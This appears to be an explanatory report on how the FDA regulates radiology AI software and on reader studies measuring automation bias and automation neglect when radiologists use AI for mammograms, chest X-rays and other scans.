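The FDA denied the petition on 1 April 2026 in a 16-page letter. Much of the letter concerned Harrison.ai's assumption that a company with one clearance knows how to develop the next product safely.

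According to Carey, the FDA looked at every application it had cleared under one CAD product code over several years. It had put all of them on hold at some point, in every case partly because of problems with the developer's performance testing or the results. Many of those developers already had a CAD authorisation, but their experience had not prevented the problems. Under the exemption, the FDA could not have asked for better tests before sale.

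The letter also explained why a company that tests one kind of program well may not test another kind well. A test of a CADe program must show whether it finds abnormalities that nobody has pointed out. A CADx program scores a spot that the user has already chosen, so its test must show whether the score separates cancers from harmless lesions. The two tests need different images and different ways of establishing the correct answers, so a company could do the first very well and still choose the wrong patients for the second.

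The FDA also did not accept monitoring after sale as a substitute for review. Under the petition, each manufacturer would have judged the risk of its own device and decided what monitoring was proportionate, and the agency would have had no way to evaluate the individual plans. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* adds that the agency cited variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring. Harrison.ai had argued that the FDA already had the power to grant the exemption, and pointed to partial exemptions from 2018. Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *This Week at FDA* that the agency argued it legally could not.

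### Can a radiologist see that the software is wrong?

To meet the third factor, Harrison.ai claimed that changes affecting safety are "readily detected by users, licensed radiologists, through visual examination of the images" or by routine testing. The FDA rejected this, saying that nobody might know the true state of an individual patient's disease until after the software's output has led to a misdiagnosis.

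The agency's example was the screening mammogram. Suppose the software marks a faint patch that the radiologist thinks is harmless. The mark may be a false alarm, or the patch may be an early cancer that she does not recognise. Looking harder may change her mind, but it can't settle the question, because the patch may look the same in both cases, and often only a biopsy can show which it is. If she dismisses the mark, the woman has no biopsy, and a missed cancer may be found two years later as an interval cancer. If she accepts a false mark, she learns of the error only after a healthy woman has had a biopsy.

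Missed cancers are harder still, because when the software marks nothing and the radiologist sees nothing, neither result gives anyone a reason to check. A mark at least gives her a place to look and a possible reason for a biopsy.

A radiologist can see at once that the software has marked a surgical clip, but she would struggle to notice a fall in the share of cancers it flags. This undermines Harrison.ai's broader claim that users readily detect the changes that matter. In the invented screening programme from earlier, the software flagged 80% of cancers. Suppose an update lowers this to 70%. A radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year sees about 30 women with cancer, so the number the software correctly flags falls from 24 to 21. She would have to notice three missing flags in a year, among some 250 false ones, when chance alone can easily move the number by more than three. She also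 doesn't know which flags are correct when she reads the mammograms.

Across 100,000 women, the same update would reduce correctly flagged cancers from 480 to 420. A single radiologist couldn't see that change, but a registry that linked flags to later diagnoses probably would pick it up. Such pooled records are the best reply to the FDA, because the third factor allows for routine testing as well as visual examination. But that factor also requires users to detect the change before it causes harm, and a registry that waits for cancers to appear would detect it afterwards. A developer that tested each update on a fixed set of mammograms with known outcomes could catch the change in time. The FDA would then want to know who had chosen the set and what result would stop the release.

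The information that radiologists do have seldom reaches the agency. The American College of Radiology wrote that a radiologist who disagrees with the software rarely stops to report it to the FDA's adverse-event database. She puts her own conclusion in the radiology report and moves on. One disagreement proves little, since the radiologist may be wrong, but thousands might show that a program had changed. RSNA asked the FDA to let hospitals and radiologists, as well as vendors, report such problems directly.

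The FDA can leave the diagnosis to the radiologist and doubt that she can spot the software's mistakes without contradicting itself. She can judge a patch on a scan for herself and act on that judgment without knowing whether the software was right. But she can't guarantee the software's accuracy, so her presence is a poor reason to skip testing it. The letter concerned review before sale, not liability. Still, a developer who tells a court that any competent radiologist would have caught the software's error may now have to explain why the FDA thought otherwise.

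Because clinicians' oversight has limits, the law professor Nicholson Price wants regulators to test medical AI as an independent tool, with minimal oversight by clinicians, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). Experts would then spot-check it once it is on the market. Price argues that such systems could serve places with few doctors. The American College of Radiology also suggested a shift towards testing the software alone, arguing that studies of whether it improves users' reading of images may matter less if the FDA requires users who can already interpret them without help.

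The college's argument is hard to reconcile with the history of computer-aided detection. The British readers who missed more unmarked cancers when they had the software were professionals, and a test of the program alone could not have revealed that effect. Price's proposal avoids this problem only where the software works alone. If a radiologist also reads the image, the developer needs to test the two together.

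### Planning changes in advance

The FDA suggested that developers could achieve some of Harrison.ai's aims with a *predetermined change control plan*. The agency normally evaluates a device at one point in time, and a significant change may need a new submission. This approach suits an X-ray machine better than a program whose developer wants to retrain it every few months. RSNA complained that keeping a model "locked" after clearance can increase the risk to patients, because scanners and patients change.

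A developer can include a change control plan in its original application, describing future modifications and how it will assess each one. Suppose the maker of a program for lung nodules expects hospitals to buy a new type of CT scanner. It could propose to retrain the program on images from that scanner, test the new version on scans kept out of the training, and release it only if sensitivity stayed above 90% with no more false marks than before. If the FDA accepted the plan, the company could release the new version without another submission, but only if it passed those tests.

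The FDA used such plans as early as 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Congress did not specifically authorise them until 2022, and the FDA published its final guidance on plans for AI devices in August 2025.

Under a plan, the FDA makes its decision earlier, whereas Harrison.ai's proposal would have removed that decision. This makes plans safer but less useful to a company like Harrison.ai. A developer has to know roughly what it will change, and a plan for a nodule program doesn't help a company sell a new program for brain haemorrhage. RSNA wanted the FDA to make the plans mandatory, with a published history of every version. It also doubted that vendors could adequately monitor their own programs in hospitals that use several companies' programs, because no vendor can see how all those programs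 affect one another.

### The discussion paper on generative AI

The four categories suit programs with a narrow task and a predictable kind of output. Generative AI, which can write text and answer open questions, does not fit them easily. The Congressional Research Service wrote in June 2026 that the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device that uses generative AI. On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper with 26 questions about how it should regulate such devices.

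The paper proposes to judge risk on two axes, which Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, describes. One concerns what the software does, in four steps:

1. It gives information without directing anyone.
2. It directs someone to act.
3. It acts under a health professional's supervision.
4. It acts with full autonomy.

The other axis is how much harm could result if someone relied on a wrong output. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) contrasts a program that gives a risk score for a future heart problem with one that tells a patient to seek emergency care. In radiology, a program that described a lump in a woman's breast would be at the first step, and one that sent her a normal result with no doctor involved would be at the fourth. A mistake by either program could be fatal, so the two would differ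 mainly on the first axis.

Lenz's reasoning for that axis is that more autonomous software gets less oversight, so a wrong output is more likely to cause harm. This is plausible for the extremes but less certain at the lower end, where the framework gives credit for a human check that may be weak. The ImageChecker only marked places on a film, yet the absence of a mark seems to have led some readers to miss cancers. If the FDA wants to know how likely an error is to reach the patient, it will also need to ask how often users follow the software when it is wrong.

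The agency is considering an approach to testing before sale that is loosely based on how doctors qualify, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. A developer would first run the device through standard test questions and datasets, then confirm the results in a more realistic setting, for example by running the software silently alongside normal care. Covington notes that the paper does not specify how much evidence each level of risk would require, or how the levels relate to the three existing device classes.

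The paper also asks whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards. Four months earlier, the agency had rejected Harrison.ai's version of this trade-off, which would have let manufacturers decide how much monitoring was enough. Under the approach raised in the paper, the FDA could set the terms itself. Lenz doubts that the agency will follow through, because it has long said that it might accept such trade-offs but, in her experience, has been reluctant to make them.

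None of this is policy yet. The FDA says on its web page for *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that the paper is neither guidance nor a proposal to change the agency's approach, and that it leaves open whether the ideas would need new legal powers. Covington warns that formal policy could be months or years away.

Industry and radiologists disagreed about the FDA's legal powers well before the paper came out. After an FDA advisory meeting on generative AI in November 2024, AdvaMed, which lobbies for device makers, argued that the agency's existing powers before and after sale were sufficient. The American College of Radiology said that the FDA needed to update its regulatory pathways (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*).

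The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes with some refinements. The Chamber, whose members include device makers and health systems, wants clinicians' oversight to be central to the rules' design. Vaidya (2026) reported in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing healthcare providers told the FDA that technology companies should be responsible for the devices' safety and performance because they are best placed to evaluate them.

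## Experiments in which the AI is wrong on purpose

The FDA doubted that radiologists can always tell when software is wrong. Hospitals struggle to measure how often radiologists follow its wrong advice, because the correct diagnosis may not be known for years. Researchers avoid this problem with reader studies, in which radiologists interpret old scans with known outcomes. To test the effect of wrong advice, they either make it up or pick cases that a real product got wrong.

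### Twelve wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with help from a simulated AI system. The radiologists believed it was real, but the researchers controlled every suggestion.

The ratings used the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS), a standard scale that ties a radiologist's impression to what should happen next.

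| BI-RADS category | Meaning | Usual next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Assessment incomplete | More images, or a comparison with old ones |
| 1 | Nothing to report | Routine screening |
| 2 | Benign finding | Routine screening |
| 3 | Probably benign (at most a 2% chance of cancer) | Another look in about six months |
| 4 | Suspicious | Biopsy |
| 5 | Almost certainly cancer | Biopsy |
| 6 | Cancer that a biopsy has already proved | Treatment |

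A one-step error in a mammogram's BI-RADS category means a biopsy if it moves the woman from category 3 to 4, but makes no difference to her care if it moves her from 1 to 2.

The simulated system suggested the correct category for each of the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it. It then suggested a wrong category for 12 of the remaining 40. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023) gives the average experience of each group.

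| Radiologists | Average experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 2.8 years | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 5.4 years | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 15.2 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

In the 12 cases where the AI's suggestion was wrong, an inexperienced radiologist typically got two or three ratings right and a very experienced one got five or six. Dratsch told RSNA that the team had expected the wrong suggestions to sway less experienced readers but was surprised that they also swayed the experts.

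Every reading came with a suggestion, so the experiment doesn't show how the same radiologists would have rated those 12 mammograms without one. If the 12 were harder than the rest, this would explain part of the drop, though surely not 60 percentage points of it. A radiologist who chose category 3 when the right answer was 2 also counted as wrong, just like one who dismissed a tumour, so the percentages are not rates of missed cancer.

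### Cancers that a real product missed

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, avoided both problems by using a commercial product from Lunit and having each reader interpret every case without it first. The ten readers came from the UK's national breast screening programme and had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms while a camera tracked their eyes, then read the same 60 six weeks later with the software, which outlined any area it scored at 10 or more out of 100. The researchers had picked cases on which the software often failed. It missed 14 of the 40 cancers and raised false alarms on 14 of the 20 healthy women.

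On the 14 cancers that the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without it to 39% with it, or from ten cancers found to five or six. In 2004, Alberdi and colleagues found a similar gap, of 25 points, for cancers that much older software had not marked.

On the 14 false alarms, the readers did better with the software. Median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so the typical reader correctly cleared five or six of these healthy women, up from three. A possible reason is that the analysis counts a score of 35 out of 100 as a false alarm, but a radiologist may well find it reassuring. In an example from AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the software put three outlines on a normal mammogram and scored them at 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers had marked something suspicious on it when reading without the software,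 but only two did so with it.

Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, concludes that false flags pose comparatively little risk to radiologists' judgment. That conclusion is too strong, since readers who dismiss a false score of 35 might not dismiss one of 95. The readers may also have become more reluctant to recall anyone the second time, which would both lower sensitivity and raise specificity.

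The researchers used eye-tracking data to try to explain why the readers missed more cancers. On the cancers the software had missed, the readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eye on one spot) per second with the software, compared with 0.47 without it. Over a 25-second reading, that is a difference of less than one fixation. On the false alarms, the average fixation shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. According to Hall, the researchers saw no such changes when the software was right, and they attribute the missed cancers to reduced search.

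The drop in fixations fits that explanation, but a 6% drop is unlikely on its own to cut detection almost in half. Some readers probably looked straight at the tumour and dismissed it because the software had not outlined it. An average over the whole mammogram could also hide a larger change at the tumour itself.

*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), another eye-tracking experiment, found that radiologists detected cancer more accurately with AI. They spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. Searching this way is efficient if the cancer is in one of the suspicious areas, but radiologists could miss a cancer that the software has overlooked.

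### Why a missing flag is harder to resist

A radiologist can check a false flag by looking at the marked spot, but to catch a cancer the software missed, she would have to search every unflagged mammogram as though the software weren't there.

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) shows that radiologists give up a suspicion much more readily than they acquire one. Three Swedish breast radiologists double-read the mammograms of 758 women, half of whom had cancer, and did so again six weeks later with Lunit's software. With the software's output on the screen, they withdrew a total of 168 suspicions and added six. About a third of the withdrawn suspicions concerned women who had cancer.

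The radiologists mostly withdrew suspicions that they had rated as BI-RADS 3, and they withdrew subtle signs, such as a slight distortion of the tissue, more readily than calcifications. So the software had the most influence when the radiologist was already unsure. After the consensus discussions, the team using the software missed 39 cancers that it had found without it, and found 16 that it had missed without it. It also correctly cleared 71 more healthy women.

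Radiologists may also assume that software rarely misses anything. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists look for aneurysms, weak bulges in the brain's arteries that can burst. Many of them trusted that the developer had tuned its program to catch nearly everything, and they worried little about what it might miss.

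The same experiment shows that being able to inspect a flag protected specialists from false alarms better than it protected residents. Half of the 20 scans contained a false alarm that the program had actually produced. Without the program, the three residents were certain in 63% of their ratings that there was no aneurysm at the spot. With it, that fell to 23%, and they asked for more than twice as many follow-up MRI scans. The three specialist neuroradiologists gave that rating 63% of the time both with and without the program. They could tell a looping artery from an aneurysm, but a resident with a few months' training often can't. However, the residents found all of the real aneurysms with the program, compared with 69% without it.

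False flags can mislead experienced readers too. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, asked radiologists whether each of 90 chest X-rays needed a follow-up CT scan, first alone and then with three versions of a sham AI. On eight normal X-rays that the sham AI labelled abnormal, the rate of needless follow-up rose from 51% to between 80% and 86%. On four cancers that it labelled normal, the rate of misses rose from 3% to between 21% and 33%. One likely reason for the false alarms is that an extra CT scan had no consequences for the radiologists in the experiment, while a missed cancer would have reflected badly on them.

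Al-Bazzaz and colleagues distinguish two effects that are both called automation bias. Software can pull a radiologist towards its own balance between missed cancers and false alarms, so that one kind of error falls as the other rises. It can also lead her to make more errors of both kinds. Their own results and those of Taib and colleagues look like the first effect, which a screening programme might even want if it chose the balance well. Bernstein and colleagues found more errors of both kinds.

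### How much of this would happen in a clinic

Half of the women in the Swedish experiment had cancer, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in ordinary screening. When the hospital originally screened these women, its radiologists caught 61% of the cancers and cleared 98% of the healthy women. The radiologists in the experiment, reading without AI, caught 81% of the cancers but cleared only 67% of the healthy women. They were different people and had no earlier images for comparison, but Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think they gradually noticed how common cancer was and became quicker to suspect it.

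Unaided readers in such experiments do not perform like unaided readers in a clinic. With the software, the Swedish team still caught 75% of the cancers, more than the original screening had, so ordinary screening would probably have missed some of the cancers that the team missed only when using the software. The same caution applies to the 71% in the eye-tracking study. Without the software, the typical reader there would have recalled 11 of the 14 healthy women with false alarms, and no screening programme could work that way.

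The readers also knew that their mistakes would not harm patients. They might look harder in a clinic, where mistakes could be fatal, but clinics also have queues and interruptions. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology (the examination of tissue samples), found that participants relied on AI more when time was short. Most reader studies leave out that pressure, so they may understate how much doctors rely on AI in practice.

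In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* warns that the study's figures don't transfer directly to practice, partly because the system was simulated. A high error rate could bias the results in either direction. It leads a radiologist to make far more errors in total than she would with a good product, but it also gives her more chances to notice that the advice is unreliable. With a product that is nearly always right, she might be more likely to follow each rare error.

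The harm depends on how many errors the software makes and how often radiologists follow them. In the earlier invented screening programme of 10,000 women, the software missed 12 of the 60 cancers. If the absence of a flag lowered the radiologists' detection of those 12 by 32 percentage points, they would miss about four more. They would make up that loss if the software's flags raised their detection of the other 48 by about eight percentage points. A product can therefore cause some misses and still save lives overall, if it improves detection enough elsewhere. Such an improvement may be achievable. *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* (Hall, 2026) describes a prospective study in which AI brought general radiologists' cancer detection close to that of breast specialists.

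The samples are too small for exact estimates. The 32-point drop is based on ten readers and 14 missed cancers. Bernstein and colleagues excluded one of their six radiologists, who had seen through the cover story. The other five each read four wrongly cleared cancers, for a total of 20 readings in each condition. However, wrong advice has repeatedly made radiologists perform worse in experiments with different readers, diseases and software, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

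### What reduces the effect

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. Researchers have therefore tried changing what radiologists see, when they see it and what they know about AI beforehand.

Dratsch suggested showing how confident the software is. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), an experiment on breast cancer care, users agreed less with the AI and took longer to decide when it displayed low confidence. High confidence slightly raised their trust. Displaying confidence helps only if the software's confidence is low when it is wrong. A cancer that the software scores 5 out of 100 looks to the radiologist like a confident normal result, and in the eye-tracking study the software would not have displayed such a score.

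Explanations of the AI's output have helped radiologists in some experiments but not in others. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports an experiment in Milan, led by Filippo Pesapane, in which six radiologists read 200 mammograms. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. When the radiologists saw the AI's rating first, they followed it in 36% of the altered cases. With a heatmap, which colours the areas that influenced the AI, this fell to 18%. But the session with heatmaps always came last, so the radiologists may have become warier with practice.

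In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned a much larger group of 92 radiologists to different kinds of explanation. Neither heatmaps nor a list of the features behind each rating did much to stop them from following wrong suggestions. A senior radiologist, not a real model, drew the heatmaps, but the larger group and random assignment make this the more persuasive result.

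Large language models can generate written explanations for their advice. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, some with advice from GPT-4. When the advice was wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis 25% to 31% of the time if they saw a brief answer, 30% if they saw step-by-step reasoning, and 63% to 80% if they saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses. Step-by-step reasoning produced the best accuracy overall, but these figures don't suggest that it made wrong advice easier to reject than a brief answer did. The comparison is rough because GPT-4 was wrong on only four to seven of the 20 cases, depending on the format.

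In a Korean experiment with 100 chest cases, readers accepted the model's wrong suggestions more often when they came with a well-argued explanation, according to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* (August 2026). In one case, four of five readers accepted the wrong tumour type after reading a persuasive rationale. Readers with more expertise were less easily persuaded.

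The ImageChecker's 1998 labelling relied on radiologists reading the scan before seeing the AI's output. In the Milan experiment, this precaution made almost no difference. When the radiologists formed their own view first, they still moved to the AI's wrong rating in 34% of the altered cases, compared with 36% when they saw the AI's rating first. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* gives a more hopeful result. Participants interpreted X-rays before seeing any feedback. Wrong feedback then lowered their accuracy by about 5 percentage points (10 among students), while correct feedback raised it by 13.

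Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, still advises radiologists to read first and to write a short note each time they overrule the AI or change their own reading to match it. After a year, a department would be able to see from these notes where the software tends to fail on its patients. This seems a better reason for the practice than the hope that radiologists who form an opinion first won't be swayed by the AI's.

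General warnings about AI have done little to help radiologists. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues showed some of the radiologists in their study a video on AI's pitfalls, with limited effect. In *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust*, the type of introductory tutorial made no significant difference to how radiologists assessed lung nodules. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) found that warnings helped, but its participants were classifying tissue samples for invented diseases, so they had no expertise in the task.

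A warning about the specific case looks more promising. In the randomised trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians trained in using AI worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT, which was wrong in three. Half of the physicians also saw the chatbot's general accuracy and a traffic light showing how three other language models rated the advice in that case. Their reasoning scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half's (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The physicians were not interpreting scans, however, and a second imaging program would help a radiologist only if it caught cancers the first one missed.

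### Carelessness and the typical reader

In negligence cases, courts compare a radiologist with a reasonably competent colleague. Suppose a woman sues over a cancer that both the software and the radiologist missed. The radiologist could point out that half of the experienced readers in the eye-tracking study found five or fewer of the 14 cancers that the software had missed. If most competent readers would make the same error when shown the same screen, the error is hard to blame on individual carelessness.

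The woman's lawyer could use the same study to argue the opposite. Without the software, the typical reader found ten of the 14, so the tumour was probably visible to a competent radiologist who looked properly. Both arguments rest on sound figures, but they differ in whether the competent colleague used for comparison has the software.

It seems fairer to judge the radiologist against colleagues working under the same conditions, and to ask whoever set those conditions about the rest of the gap. On every scan where the software outlines nothing, the radiologist has to avoid being falsely reassured. The hospital decides whether she sees the output before she has formed an opinion, and the developer decides how suspicious an area must look before the software outlines it. Taib and colleagues want developers to set thresholds that miss fewer cancers without adding prompts, since readings took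 34 seconds with four or more prompts and 25 with none. An existing product can't easily do both, because a lower threshold catches more cancers by outlining more places. The radiologist on duty rarely makes the resulting choice between slower readings and more missed cancers.

This doesn't excuse every radiologist who follows a wrong result. The very experienced readers in the study by Dratsch and colleagues still gave the correct rating nearly half the time when the suggestion was wrong, and a radiologist who signs a report without studying the images is careless regardless of the software's output. A record of her opinion before she saw the output would help to distinguish a careless reading from one swayed by the software. If she had noted a suspicious shadow and then left it out of her report, a reviewer could ask why.

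Keeping a record of the AI's result can also make radiologists defer to it more. Bernstein and colleagues told radiologists in some sessions that the result would stay in the patient's file, and in another that it would be deleted. On normal X-rays that the AI had wrongly flagged, the radiologists recommended needless follow-up 86% of the time when the result would be kept and 80.5% when it would be deleted. The difference is small, but it fits comments from two radiologists in the aneurysm experiment, who said they would feel compelled for legal reasons to follow up a flag even if they doubted there was an aneurysm.

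## Chest X-rays: how radiologists weigh an AI's probability against their own

Experiments with planted errors show that wrong advice can mislead radiologists, but a hospital choosing software also needs to know whether usually good advice helps them read better. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 227 radiologists and the chest X-rays of 324 patients. The AI alone was more accurate than most of the radiologists, yet showing them its predictions did not make them more accurate on average.

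### The experiment

The radiologists read X-rays under four conditions: alone, with the AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history contained the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI was CheXpert, an academic program from 2019 that uses only the image to estimate a probability for each of 14 findings. Before starting, the radiologists learned how accurate the program was and saw its output for 50 example patients. They then gave their own probabilities on a slider and said whether each finding needed treatment or follow-up.

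Most of them (159) read X-rays of 60 patients, a different 15 in each condition. Another 33, at a hospital group in Vietnam, read X-rays of the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same X-ray. The remaining 35 read X-rays of 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. The repeated readings let the researchers see how each radiologist changed her mind about the same patient.

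No definitive test exists for most of these findings, so the researchers asked five experienced chest specialists to assess every patient. A finding counted as present if the average of their probability estimates was above 50%. "Accuracy" therefore means agreement with the panel, and a radiologist who noticed something real that the panel had missed would be scored as less accurate. The results held up under several other definitions of the right answer.

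The main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity (a pale area where the lung should look dark) and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest. The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a radiologist or the AI gives a higher probability to a random patient with the finding than to a random patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. The AI scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. Combining the AI's probability with a radiologist's in a statistical formula raised the score to 0.88.

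When the radiologists could see the AI's predictions, the gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18%. But their average accuracy did not change significantly, and they took about 4% longer. Having the clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%, which suggests that radiologists can use information the AI doesn't have.

The average was flat because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Radiologists did better with the AI when it gave a finding a very low probability, and worse when it gave one in the middle of the range. More evidence can't make someone who combines it correctly less accurate on average, because she could always disregard it. The radiologists must therefore have been combining the AI's probability with their own badly.

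### Combining 30% and 70%

Suppose that 10% of patients have an opacity. After looking at a patient's X-ray, the radiologist estimates the probability of an opacity at 30%, and the AI's output is 70%. If the two estimates are independent evidence, the correct combined probability is 90%, higher than their average of 50%.

The calculation is easier with odds. Before anyone looks at the X-ray, the odds of an opacity are 1 to 9. The radiologist's 30% means odds of 3 to 7, so what she saw multiplied the starting odds by 27/7, or about 3.9. The AI's 70% means odds of 7 to 3, so its evidence multiplied them by 21. Using both:

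1/9 × 27/7 × 21 = 9

Odds of 9 to 1 are a probability of 90%. This is higher than either opinion because 30% and 70% are both well above the starting 10%, so both are evidence for an opacity.

But the radiologist and the AI use the same X-ray. A fold of skin that resembles an opacity may well mislead both, and the AI's 70% then partly repeats evidence she has already taken into account. To combine the two estimates correctly, she would need to know, among patients she would rate at 30%, how much more often the AI gives 70% to those with an opacity than to those without one. The middle row of the table uses an invented value for this ratio.

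| How much of the AI's evidence is new to her | The AI multiplies her odds by | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 21 | 90% |
| Some of it | 3 | 56% |
| None of it | 1 | 30% |

Agarwal and colleagues estimated how radiologists actually combine the two, using this equation:

log(reported odds) = *b* × log(AI's multiplier) + *d* × log(radiologist's own odds)

Someone who combines the evidence correctly has *b* and *d* both equal to 1. The radiologists' *d* was 0.88, so they gave their own opinion nearly full weight. Their *b* was only 0.26, so they gave the AI too little weight, a mistake the researchers call *automation neglect*. The equation also fitted their behaviour best with the multiplier for independent evidence (21 in the example), as if the AI had not looked at the same X-ray. The researchers call this second mistake *signal dependence neglect*.

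With those weights, the radiologist in the example would report about 51%. That is much too low if the AI's evidence is all new to her and much too high if none of it is. The two mistakes partly offset each other, and in the middle row she ends up close to the right answer by luck.

The second mistake can also send her in the wrong direction. Suppose she estimates 60% and the AI gives 30%. Because 30% is above the starting 10%, treating it as independent evidence raises her estimate, to about 67% with the weights above. But an X-ray that leads her to 60% would usually lead the AI to a high probability too. The AI's 30% is therefore a reason to doubt the opacity, and she should lower her estimate. The researchers calculated that in about 22% of readings, the estimate should move in the opposite direction from the one independent evidence would suggest. In those readings, seeing the AI's probability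 increased the average error by 4 percentage points. In another 52%, where the direction was right but the change could be too large, the error rose by 3 points. In the remaining 25%, it fell by 9.5 points. Weighted by frequency, these effects almost exactly cancel.

The data don't fit the simpler explanation that the radiologists feared being sued, because they lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a finding was absent. A radiologist worried about liability might raise her estimate when the AI is more suspicious than she is, but never lower it when the AI is less suspicious. However, nobody could sue over these X-rays, so liability could still influence radiologists' estimates in a clinic.

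The same radiologist can show signs of both automation neglect and automation bias, although the two sound like opposites. With a *b* of 0.26, she gives good advice too little weight and still moves towards bad advice. If the bad advice is based on the same misleading shadow she has already noticed, she should hardly move.

### Giving the case to one or the other

If radiologists are bad at combining the AI's prediction with their own judgment, a hospital might do better to assign each case to either the AI or a radiologist alone. The AI's probability is available before anyone opens the X-ray, so the hospital can use it to sort cases. When the AI predicted with confidence that a finding was absent, radiologists did better with its help than without it, but the AI alone did better still. When the AI's prediction was uncertain, radiologists alone did better than the AI, and seeing the prediction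 made them worse.

The best way to divide cases between radiologists and the AI depends on the cost of a mistake. Agarwal and colleagues priced a radiologist's reading at $10 and treated a missed finding as twice as bad as a false alarm, in line with the radiologists' own decisions. If a missed opacity costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case alone. As that cost rises, radiologists should take more cases, up to about half, and read most of them without seeing the AI's prediction. The most accurate division made fewer costly errors than radiologists working alone and saved about $4.90 a case. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, the best plan would instead have them read about four fifths of the cases with the AI's help, even if a missed opacity cost $10,000.

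These savings are harder to achieve in a hospital. The calculation covers one finding at a time, but an X-ray that the AI has confidently cleared of opacities may still show a broken rib. Unless the AI is reliable on everything the radiologist would look for, someone still has to look at the image. The researchers also calculated the best division of cases from existing readings, without testing it. Radiologists might read the uncertain cases differently if they knew they were getting only those.

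*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) later tested such a division on a different task. Members of the public judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, with probabilities from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The first stage, with 1,501 participants, measured how often people were right at each level of AI confidence. When the AI put the chance that a statement was true below 33% or above 69%, people would have done better by copying it. When it said 50%, they were right 62% of the time, so they had or found information that the AI's probability didn't reflect. The researchers used these results to predict the accuracy of several divisions of work, then tested those divisions on new participants.

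| When the AI is confident | When the AI is uncertain | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Person without AI | Person without AI | 68.9% |
| Person sees the AI's probability | Person sees the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI alone | AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI alone | Person without AI | 74.7% |
| AI alone | Person sees the AI's probability | 74.9% |

Dividing the cases helped, but once the AI had decided the ones it was confident about, showing people its probability for the rest made no significant difference. When people had to decide every case, seeing the AI's probability did help them, unlike in the X-ray experiment. One likely reason is that the participants' unaided judgements had little in common with GPT-4o's, so there was less evidence to count twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) similarly finds, in a theoretical model, that people who double-count shared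 evidence still benefit from AI when the overlap is small. With a moderate overlap, they benefit only if the AI is capable enough, and a weak one makes their decisions worse. A better program than CheXpert might therefore have helped the radiologists even if they had kept making both mistakes.

The two experiments suggest different reasons why people underuse AI. The fact-checkers gave the AI's probability roughly the right weight but were overconfident in their own information, while the radiologists gave the AI too little weight. This matters for training, since telling people to trust the AI more won't correct overconfidence. However, the fact-checkers were laypeople, so the radiologists' results are a better guide to how radiologists use AI.

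The fact-checking paper also estimates the results with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model from 2026. The best division would still give people a substantial share of the statements, though a far smaller one, but it would be only negligibly more accurate than leaving everything to the AI.

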